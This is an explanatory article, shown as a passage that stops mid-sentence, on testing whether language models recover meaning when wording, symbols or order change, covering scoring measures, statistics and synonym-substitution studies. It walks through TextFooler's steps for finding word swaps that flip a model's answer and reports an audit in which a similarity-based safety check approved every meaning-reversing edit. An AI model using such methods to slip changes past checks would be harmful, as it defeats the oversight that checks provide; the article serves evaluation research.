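# Testing whether language models recover meaning when wording, symbols and order change

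## What does it mean to test whether meaning survives a change of wording?

A language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can answer a question or write a page. To test how much of a text a model understands, researchers can change the text's words, symbols or order and check whether the model's output still fits the original meaning. Typical changes, called perturbations, include swapping words for synonyms, turning sentences into emoji, deleting words and shuffling parts of the text.

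Researchers alter texts because a correct answer to an unaltered one is hard to interpret. Kunievsky and Evans point out in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) that a model may answer correctly because the wording resembles examples from its training, or because the question follows a familiar template. Success across many forms of the same meaning is better evidence, and *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) treats it as a sign that the model represents meaning to some degree. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the changes preserved the meaning, and on whether the model worked from the altered text or filled it in from memory and expectation.

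### Surface form and meaning

The surface form of a text is its words, symbols and order, as distinct from what it says. "The shop shuts at noon" and "The store closes at midday" share only two words but tell a customer the same thing. In the philosopher Gottlob Frege's classic example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Someone who knows this should give the same facts about Venus whichever name a questioner uses. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) uses this expectation to test language models.

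Researchers disagree about what meaning is beyond form. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define it as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. Understanding an expression then means recovering the intent from the words. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to predict their messages from statistical patterns alone. It could pass for one of them in small talk but could not help the other improvise a weapon against a bear, because it has never connected the words to any objects. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Other researchers disagree, and *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) returns to the question in terms of probability, examining how much any system can infer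 about what speakers intend, however much text it observes.

In perturbation tests, the meaning of a text is the facts a competent reader could restate or answer questions about, which is a more modest standard than communicative intent. Meaning recovery is a model's success at restating those facts or answering questions about them when it receives only the perturbed version. A model could do this well without understanding the text in Bender and Koller's sense.

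### Tokens, prompts and memorisation

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. Before the model processes it, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A change that looks small to a person can therefore change the tokens a lot. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters inside words, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". Common words have their own tokens, but the scrambled words are split into unfamiliar pieces. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that keyboard errors and similar damage split words into more tokens. A synonym usually only replaces one familiar token with another.

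The main rival explanation for any success is memorisation, in which the model reproduces a text or fact from its training data (the text it learned from) instead of working it out from the input. If the damaged passage comes from a famous novel, a handful of surviving words may be enough for the model to recall the rest. Testers guard against this by choosing material the model is unlikely to have seen. Cao and colleagues used news questions from March to August 2023. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, matched excerpts from sources such as Wikipedia with unpublished student essays on the same topics. Testers also alter known material. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite school mathematics problems with new numbers, names and settings, so that a remembered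 answer would be wrong.

None of these precautions stops a model from using its general knowledge of similar passages to guess words. New material rules out recall of the passage itself, but a model that has never seen a particular restaurant review can still guess that the missing word in "the waiter brought the ___" is "bill" or "menu".

### The test in symbols

Let x be the original text, T a perturbation, and f(x) the model's output for x. The model's output for the perturbed text T(x) is then f(T(x)). A tester can compare f(T(x)) with f(x), with a known correct answer y, or with the original text x.

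Comparison with f(x) measures consistency, and comparison with y measures accuracy. A model can be consistent but wrong, as in Ohmer and colleagues' example of a model that answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the correct answer is Rabat. Testing for consistency has the practical advantage of needing no answer key. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, which *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) describes as checking whether a pair of outputs stands in the expected relation, whatever the correct output may be.

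Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, though. A program that answers "yes" to every question satisfies f(T(x)) = f(x) for every perturbation. Kunievsky and Evans therefore require two things of a model. Write τ(p) for the intent behind a prompt p, and π(· | p) for the probabilities the model assigns to its possible responses. Then for any two prompts p and q:

- if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q) (consistency);
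- if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q) (sensitivity).

The sensitivity condition requires a meaning-changing control, a small edit that alters what the text says, so a model that reads the text should change its answer. The definition uses probabilities because many systems choose words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because a model that shifts between "three" and "3" would fail it without having misunderstood anything. Kunievsky and Evans therefore offer a relaxed version, in which an evaluator assigns values to the responses and the two distributions of values need only be within a distance ε of each other.

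### Rebuilding a text and answering about it

In a rebuilding test, the model must restore the original, and the tester compares f(T(x)) with x. In an answering test, the model receives T(x) and a question, and only needs to give the answer it would have given from x. Cao and colleagues ran both tests on the same scrambled news sentences. They added the questions because unscrambling is an unusual task for a model, so a poor result might reflect trouble with the instruction rather than the text.

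A model can answer a question about a corrupted text without reconstructing the text. In the golf example, the question is who won the tournament, with four names to choose from. A model that matches "oJn amRh" to "Jon Rahm" can answer without recovering the rest of the sentence. It might even pick the right name from general knowledge of golf, without using the sentence at all. A model could also reconstruct the text and still answer wrongly. It could restore every word of an arithmetic problem and then get the sum wrong, or reproduce a well-known paragraph from memory and fail a question that requires an inference from it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, study when a corrupted input still yields the target answer, and they caution that matching outputs do not by themselves show that the model carried out the same computation.

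Rebuilding can be strict or loose. In *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) describe an encoder C that compresses the text into a short code z = C(x) and a decoder D that expands the code into a reconstruction x̂ = D(z). Strict rebuilding requires x̂ = x. Their looser standard is U(x̂) ≥ U(x) − ε, where U measures how well a text serves some task and ε is the loss a user will tolerate. Under this standard, a request for a four-day trip to Lisbon without a rental car may come back in different words and still count as recovered if a travel planner would act on it in the same way. In one of Lupyan and Yang's reconstructions, the original had a man moving into "an apartment downtown with his spouse", and the model returned "an apartment building with his wife". Both changes are errors under the strict standard, but under the loose one "wife" is harmless and the loss of "downtown" matters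 only if someone needs to know where he lives.

### What a perturbation should do to meaning

Some perturbations, such as replacing a word with a good synonym, should preserve meaning, so a change in the model's answer counts against it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance test. But replacements that look similar can affect meaning differently. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) gives three examples: replacing "sad" with "unhappy" preserves the claim, replacing "wine" with "champagne" adds information, and replacing "saxophone" with "electric guitar" contradicts the original. Automatic methods can miss these differences because many choose replacements by closeness in a numerical map of word use, where "good" and "bad" are often close together, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska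 warn in *The King is Naked* (2022).

Emoji compression, which rewrites a text as a short sequence of emoji, and word deletion should lose some of the meaning. Such a perturbation T can turn two texts x and x′ that differ on some fact into the same text, so that T(x) = T(x′). The model then receives identical input and can answer correctly for both texts only by luck. A sound test therefore requires correct answers about the facts that survive and an answer such as "I don't know" about the others. A high score on facts that the perturbation removed is evidence of memorisation or of lucky guesses based on what is usually true.

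It is not always easy to tell what meaning a change of wording has removed. Researchers sometimes replace the content words of a text with invented ones and keep the grammar, a technique named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the result as having structure but no meaning. Yet Lupyan and Yang found that a model could often recover much of the content from such texts, so the grammar and function words evidently carry some of the meaning.

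Whether shuffling changes the meaning depends on the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues note that "Is Nicole related to Heather?" keeps its meaning when the names are swapped, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" does not. If shuffling leaves no grammatical sentence, the right response depends on one's theory. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) used a task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They described three coherent ways a model could respond to shuffled words. It could treat them as meaningless and always answer "neutral"; it could try to decipher them, fail, and spread its answers evenly; or it could ignore order and answer as before. Only the last would look like robustness, and it is arguably the least like human reading.

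Perturbations of this kind require the tester to establish the expected answer for each item. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had people label altered texts for classification tasks without seeing the original labels, and discarded texts whose label was unclear. A model passed if its answer changed when the label changed and stayed the same otherwise.

### One passage in four versions

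Take this passage as the original:

> Mara lent her bicycle to Tom on Monday. He rode it to the harbour and left it unlocked. By evening someone had stolen it.

With synonyms it might read:

> Mara loaned her bike to Tom on Monday. He rode it to the port and left it unsecured. By evening someone had taken it.

As emoji, with a bar between sentences:

> 👩 ➡️ 🚲 ➡️ 👨 | 🚲 ➡️ ⚓ 🔓 | 🌆 🦹 🚲

In fragments:

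> Mara … bicycle … Tom … Monday. … harbour … unlocked. … evening … stolen.

With the sentences in reverse order:

> By evening someone had stolen it. He rode it to the harbour and left it unlocked. Mara lent her bicycle to Tom on Monday.

| Fact in the original | Synonyms | Emoji | Fragments | Reversed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara lent a bicycle to Tom | Kept | A woman passed a bicycle to a man; names lost, gift or sale possible | Names kept; lender unclear | Kept |
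| The loan was on Monday | Kept | Lost | Monday kept; event unclear | Kept |
| Tom rode it to the harbour | Kept | Harbour or ship; rider lost | Harbour kept; rider lost | Rider may be Tom or the thief |
| It was unlocked | Kept | Probably kept | Kept | Kept |
| Someone stole it by evening | Weakened: "taken" need not mean stolen | Probably kept | Theft kept; object implied | Kept |

The synonym version is nearly faithful, but it has one error that a quick check could miss. The emoji version drops the names but still shows the direction of the transfer, whereas the fragments keep the names without showing who lent to whom. "Mara borrowed a bicycle from Tom on Monday" would leave the same first fragment, so a model that restores "Mara lent" has guessed, and the same guess would be wrong if the original had said "borrowed". Reversing the order of the sentences removes no words, but "He" now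 seems to refer to the thief.

A model could get a perfect score on all four versions if an answering test asked only whether the bicycle was locked. A rebuilding test on the emoji version could not fairly require "Monday", since a model that supplied it would have either guessed or seen the passage before.

### From word swaps to reconstruction

The early tests were all answering tests, suited to systems that could return a label or pick out an answer but could not write the original text back. In 2018 Glockner and colleagues took replacement words from websites for learners of English, used a program to substitute them into existing sentences, and paid people to check the 8,193 pairs in the final set. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues extended the tests to typos, names, negation and word order, using templates that let a tester produce many cases at once. In 2021 Sinha and colleagues shuffled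 each sentence pair in up to a hundred ways, leaving no word in its original place.

Models that generate free text made rebuilding practical. In 2023 Cao and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to restore fully scrambled sentences, and it did so almost perfectly. Researchers also began using such models to make the perturbations. Ohmer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase and translate its own test questions, reasoning that a model should at least be consistent about which wordings it treats as having the same meaning. For *FLUKE*, GPT-4o produced the edits and people checked them. Kunievsky and Evans translated prompts through a chain of languages and back into English to obtain new wordings.

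In January 2026, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reported in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that a model could turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Lupyan and Yang extended the test to whole passages, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In May, Trukhina and Vashkelis published their emoji round trip, a pilot on five cases they had written themselves. In September, Garg and Beck examined the internals of five openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, tracing where in the network the effects of a damaged word fade and a correct answer forms.

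## How is recovered meaning scored?

In a rebuilding test, the tester compares the original text with the model's reconstruction, but there is no obvious way to measure how much meaning they share. An answering test looks easier to score because each answer is right or wrong, but many individual answers can change while the total stays about the same. Either kind of score means little until the tester knows how well uninformed guessing would score and how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

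### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to the expected text and 0 otherwise. It suits multiple-choice letters, numbers and names. It is too strict for whole sentences because it gives a correct paraphrase the same score as unrelated text. For example, "Mara loaned her bike to Tom" gets 0 when the expected text is "Mara lent her bicycle to Tom".

Word overlap gives partial credit. One common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The sentences about Mara share four words out of eight, so they score 0.5. "Tom lent her bicycle to Mara" scores a perfect 1 against the original, because the index ignores order.

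### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |a| is the length of a. Two lists that point the same way score 1. Using a good synonym usually lowers the score only slightly, which is why testers often prefer this measure to word overlap.

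The weakness is that one small word can reverse a claim without moving the embedding far. Suppose that an embedding had only three entries, for topic, setting and negation:

- "The shop does not open on Sunday" is (5, 4, −1).
- "The shop does open on Sunday" is (5, 4, 1).
- "On Sundays the store stays shut" is (3, 5, −1).

The second sentence drops the "not", yet its cosine with the first is 40/42, or 0.95. The third is a fair paraphrase of the first and scores 0.94. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries without such clear labels, but the same thing happens. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence announcing that funding "may be available" for former Fulbright scholars. The cosine between that sentence and a copy with "not" inserted is 0.98. Cosine doesn't depend on which sentence comes first, so a reconstruction that dropped the "not" would also score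 0.98.

Embedding similarity can miss negation even in short sentences. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase scored 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher with eight of the models and tied with the ninth. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to training, because the models learn what a word means from the words around it, and a statement and its negation appear in similar contexts.

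Some embeddings may be able to register negation. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, notes that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's material, natural reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original and faithful rewrites about 0.06, so an ordinary comparison mostly measures wording. With overlap held equal, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The samples were small, and the set-up in the working system that Frias audited did no better than chance. That system's safety check passed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

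The reliability of a cosine score depends heavily on the embedding model. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either a negation or a harmless article such as "the" into the same sentences. With the older fastText model, the negation changed the embedding less than the article did. A Dutch model, GroNLP, separated the two kinds of edit almost completely on short descriptions of job skills. A tester can run the same check on a few dozen sentences before trusting a cosine score.

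### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment models estimate the probability of this for a pair of texts, and a tester can run one in both directions. If the original does not entail the reconstruction, the reconstruction has added or changed something. If the reconstruction does not entail the original, it has lost or changed something. For example, "Mara lent her bicycle to Tom on Monday" entails "Mara lent her bicycle to Tom", but the second does not entail the first because it omits the day. The two-way score is the lower of the two probabilities.

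*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) compared this score with others on 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each edit changed the legal effect, for instance by replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), but word overlap with the original sentences still averaged 0.93. The two-way entailment score fell from 0.784 for identical sentences to 0.265 for the edited ones. Seven embedding-based measures fell only from 1 to between 0.97 and 0.98.

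Baral acknowledges that entailment models may have achieved this result by recognising a familiar kind of edit, because they train on many examples of negation and opposites. They may also do worse on text from another author. One entailment model separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites fairly well on one of Frias's collections but was close to chance on a second, separately written one.

### Fact recall and questions

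A tester can list the facts in the original and calculate the fraction that the reconstruction states, instead of comparing whole texts. Trukhina and Vashkelis used this measure, called fact recall, for their emoji round trips. A reconstruction that keeps four of the five facts about Mara's bicycle has a recall of 0.8.

Recall does not penalise invented details. If the reconstruction gives all five facts but adds that the thieves were teenagers and that they also took two scooters, recall is still 1. To catch these additions, the tester must also compute precision, the share of the reconstruction's claims that the original supports, which here is 5/7, or 0.71. Someone also has to judge what counts as one fact, whether the day of the loan matters as much as the theft, and whether "taken" is close enough to "stolen".

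Question answering is one way to score recovered meaning. The tester writes questions from the original, gives a reader only the reconstruction, and marks the reader's answers against the original. The reader can be a person or a second model. The score covers only the facts tested, and a careless question can supply missing information: "Who stole the bicycle that Tom left unlocked?" reveals that a bicycle was stolen and that Tom had left it unlocked. A capable reader can also make up for a bad reconstruction by guessing. Allowing the answer "not stated" discourages guessing, and asking the same questions without any text shows how many a reader can guess.

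### Grading by a person or another model

A person can notice a reversed claim, an invented detail and a harmless synonym in one reading, but people disagree about how much each should count. Baral reanalysed ratings from five law students who had scored, from 1 to 10, how well 297 simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Three students gave average ratings of about 7.6 and the other two about 4.3. For 63 percent of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart.

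The average of several raters' scores is steadier than a single rater's, but a measure that ignores meaning can still correlate with it. The difference in length between the original and the simplification correlated with the students' average rating at 0.64, higher than any embedding or entailment score. The students deducted a point for each error, and the most common error, omission, makes a text shorter. Agreement with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that an automatic score measures meaning.

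Model graders are cheaper than people and agree with them fairly well. A DeepSeek model given the students' instructions reached a correlation of 0.76. On the edited statutes, however, it gave sentences whose legal effect had changed an average of 6.7 out of 10. It gave 4.7 when "must" became "may" but 8.0 for the reverse, as if the score measured how serious the change was. A plainer instruction made it much stricter, so a grader's scores are hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

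A cosine score adds little independent evidence to a model grader's verdicts. In tests for *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates altered prompts, the two had a rank correlation of 0.57.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a check that needs no second grader. The tester damages the grader's input in graded steps, repeats each step several times, and fits a straight line:

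P = β₀ + β₁n

Here P is the grader's accuracy and n is the amount of noise. If the slope β₁ is not significantly below zero, the tester should not trust the grader on that task, because its accuracy hardly depends on the input. Khomiakov and Frellsen ran GPT-5-mini five times at each noise level. Its accuracy fell significantly on all four sets of reviews and other opinion texts as dropped words and typing errors increased. On tables of numbers, it did so in only 49 of 138 classification tasks. In the other tasks, the model may have been relying on remembered associations, although accuracy that starts near chance also has little room to fall.

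These graders labelled single texts. To test a grader that compares two texts, a tester could damage a faithful reconstruction step by step and check whether the score falls. A grader whose score doesn't fall is unfit for use. A falling score is weaker evidence, because the damage changes wording as well as meaning, so a simple count of shared words would fall too. The tester should also try small reversals of meaning like those in *LexFlip*.

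### Floor, ceiling and rescaling

A raw similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a floor, the score that a reconstruction gets by chance or generic guessing, because two unrelated texts may score 0.4. Testers often estimate the floor by comparing each reconstruction with an unrelated text of the same kind. Lupyan and Yang did this for their nonsense-word passages and found a mean similarity of 0.59 and a floor of 0.43. Another way is to score a fixed, generic output. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), on reconstructing language from brain recordings, reports that outputs that ignored the recordings still earned appreciable embedding-based scores. For a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor from blind guessing is 0.25.

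The ceiling is the score a measure gives a reconstruction that keeps all of the meaning. It is often below 1, because most measures respond to wording as well as meaning. In Cao's polar bear example, human raters scored the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1, but one embedding model scored it 0.82. A measure can also make plain mistakes. The entailment model in *LexFlip* gave identical sentences only 0.784. A fair ceiling for a rebuilding test is the average score the measure gives to paraphrases that people have checked.

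With a floor and a ceiling, the tester can rescale a score s:

rescaled score = (s − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A similarity of 0.70 with a floor of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.90 is rescaled to (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 0.60. With an assumed ceiling of 1, the same reconstruction would score 0.50. The formula also works for questions. If a reader correctly answers 18 of 20 questions from the original, 6 with no text and 12 from the reconstruction, the rescaled score is (12 − 6)/(18 − 6), or 0.50.

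Rescaling makes different measures easier to compare. The table shows Baral's averages rescaled with the formula, with identical sentences as the ceiling and unrelated ones as the floor. BERTScore matches the two texts word by word using embeddings, and LaBSE is an embedding model.

| Measure | Identical | Legal effect changed | Unrelated | Rescaled score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
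| Model grader | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.92 |
| LaBSE cosine | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.98 |

An edited sentence is still about the same people and the same road or policy, so a good measure need not give it 0. But a tester who saw a score of 0.98 would conclude that nothing important had changed. Rescaling corrects for scores that are too high overall, but it cannot make a measure sensitive to changes that barely affect its scores.

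### Why average accuracy hides change

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After a perturbation, 10 of its right answers become wrong and 8 of its wrong answers become right:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 12 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 78 percent, but correctness changes on 18 of the 100 questions. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, is therefore at least 18 percent. It could be as high as 30 percent, because the model may also have given a different wrong answer on the 12 questions it missed both times.

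Flip rate and accuracy can therefore rank models differently. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) put false health claims before medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5 percent of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1 nano's by 8.

To judge whether a fall in accuracy could be chance, a tester can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Call the number of answers that went from right to wrong b and the number that went from wrong to right c. The 70 questions that stayed right and the 12 that stayed wrong add equally to both accuracies, so only b and c bear on the difference. Without a continuity correction, the statistic is:

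(b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 8)² / (10 + 8) = 4/18 ≈ 0.22

A result would have to exceed about 3.84 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so there is no good evidence that the perturbation lowered accuracy. If 16 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, the same 18 changes would have given 196/18, or about 10.9, which is strong evidence. With so few changes, an exact version of the test is safer. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) treat each change as a coin toss and calculate the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many losses as were observed. For 10 or more losses out of 18, that probability is about 41 percent.

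McNemar's test compares how many answers change from right to wrong with how many change from wrong to right. A model with 40 changes in each direction would score 0 and still be unreliable, because the test doesn't measure the total number of changes.

### Running the unchanged prompt several times

Some of those 18 changes might have happened without any perturbation, because many systems choose words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each run, two runs differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9 that is 0.18, so a hundred such questions would produce about 18 changes between two runs of the same prompts.

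A model's answers can vary between runs even with deliberate randomness turned off. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B this way twice on about 25,000 questions, with the same settings each time, and correctness changed on 1.3 percent of them. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A tester should therefore run the original and perturbed prompts several times each, in equal numbers, and compare their success rates for each question.

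Even a change beyond this noise may have little to do with the feature the tester meant to study. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who had tested only the gender swap might have reported a gender bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues also note that flip rate misses shifts in confidence. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its most likely answer is still "yes", so the shift isn't counted.

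In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, without changing the questions. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it, using little or no step-by-step reasoning. For question i, let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers when the text is added. The average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. The average of |Δᵢ|, which they call instability, counts both. With two questions, if one improves by 40 percentage points and the other worsens by 40, the change in accuracy is 0 and the instability is 40 points.

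To estimate the noise, Zhang and colleagues drew imitation "before" and "after" groups from the unperturbed runs alone and measured how much these differed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change. Its measured instability was 6.5 points, of which 2.2 were sampling noise, leaving 4.3. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, the average fall in accuracy, similarly corrected for noise, was 19.7 points.

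Other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points on every benchmark, but its worst-affected tenth lost up to 12.2 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points on average and 53.2 on its worst tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points, on the same questions, but its average there also rose by 8.5 points, so the change was clear from the average.

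The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, so a tester cannot assume that questions fragile for one model are fragile for another. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss on its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

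## How much do synonyms change a model's answers?

A model that recovers meaning should give mostly the same answers when synonyms replace some of the words in a text. In published tests, these replacements have lowered accuracy by anywhere from 0 to about 94 percentage points. The largest losses come from old models, but the loss also depends on how the testers chose the new words and whether those words meant the same thing as the originals.

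### Three ways to substitute

The simplest method replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meaning. They wanted extra training examples for classifiers, models that assign a label to a text, but a tester can alter test questions in the same way. In a sentence of l words, their program replaces n = αl words, where α is the share to change, and leaves function words such as "the" alone. With α = 0.1, a 20-word sentence gets two new words. The program doesn't check which sense of a word the writer intended, so in one of their examples "the back roads of life" became "the backward road of life". Classifiers trained on heavily altered sentences did worse, which Wei and Zou suggest was probably because so many replacements had turned the originals into different sentences.

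A second method searches for the substitutes that do the most damage to a particular model. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote a program for this called TextFooler. It needs the classifier's confidence in each label but no access to its internals, and it works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out function words.
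2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 words whose embeddings are close to its own (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).
3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech or that moves the embedding of the whole sentence too far.
4. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, insert the candidate that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

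TextFooler's main target was BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0 to 11.5 percent when TextFooler changed about a sixth of the words. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 89.4 to 4.0 percent. The largest drop was in an older classifier, whose accuracy on Yelp reviews of local businesses fell from 96.0 to 2.1 percent. Much of the effect came from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues picked the same number of words at random and still searched for the worst substitute for each, accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 68.3 percent.

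Such a search tends to find flawed synonyms, because it keeps whatever changes the label. In one review, an older type of classifier reversed its verdict when "impossibly contrived situations" became "impossibly engineered circumstances", which replaces a criticism with a nearly neutral word. Human judges usually gave the altered texts the same label as the originals, but Jin and colleagues also describe outright errors, such as replacing "kid" with "girl". A text about a kid in a red hat who is running implies that "a kid is running" but not that "a girl is running", so a classifier should change its answer after that swap.

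The third method uses a language model to rewrite the text with synonyms that suit the context. This can avoid mistakes like "backward road", and it is now easy to do for thousands of questions. But the test depends on the quality of the rewriting model, which may replace words that the tester wanted to keep.

### Why average and worst cases differ

Random replacement and rewriting usually measure how well a model performs after a typical change of wording, while a search estimates how well it performs after the worst one. The results can differ greatly, even for the same model.

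The measured loss depends on how many rewrites a tester tries. If each rewrite of a question independently has a 5 percent chance of spoiling a correct answer, a tester who tries one rewrite per question should expect the model to lose 5 percent of its correct answers. A tester who tries 20, and counts the question as failed if any of them spoils the answer, should expect a loss of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 rewrites, the expected loss is over 99 percent. Real failures cluster on certain questions, so the loss would grow more slowly, but trying more rewrites still can't reduce it. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for each short film review and 1,134 times for each long one.

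The worst wording for one model may be harmless to another. Jin and colleagues collected long film reviews that had misled an older classifier and gave them to BERT, which labelled 87.9 percent of them correctly. A low score under a search for the worst wording is therefore evidence of what an attacker could do to one model, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users would get wrong answers.

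*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting several figures for each model. Strict accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly, expected accuracy is the average over wordings, and any-wording accuracy requires at least one correct answer. A model that gets nine of ten wordings right on every question has a strict accuracy of 0, an expected accuracy of 90 percent and an any-wording accuracy of 100 percent. Guessing inflates any-wording accuracy. Blind guessing on ten wordings of a four-option question would produce at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time.

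### A test of 23 models

In February 2026, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reported an average-case test of 23 models. The models ranged from the tiny Gemma 3 270M to Qwen3-235B and included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used three benchmarks:

- MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- SQuAD asks for answers that appear word for word in a Wikipedia passage. The test used 1,000 of its questions.
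- AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 medical cases. A model grades the answers against clinical guidelines, with a maximum of 50 points per case.

Kostić and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite every item with synonyms. They told it to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms and, on SQuAD, to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. For comparison, they also made syntactic changes, which rearrange a sentence but keep its main words. A program parsed each sentence and chose a suitable transformation, which Llama then applied. For example, changing active to passive turned "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea" into "The idea … was proposed by Abraham Maslow".

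| Benchmark | Measure | Average drop from synonyms | Average drop from syntactic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | F1, out of 100 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Guideline score, out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by a statistically significant amount for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was Gemma 3 270M, whose original score was only 13.3 percent, below the level expected from random guessing. On AMEGA, the drop was statistically significant for nine models.

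Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence. Their evidence comes mainly from MMLU, where synonyms lowered scores almost five times as much as syntactic changes did. On SQuAD, the two effects differed by only 0.66 points.

### Did the rewriting destroy technical terms?

Kostić and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed that some motives matter more for survival than others. The question asks which approach expresses this idea, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs". After the rewriting, the options looked like this:

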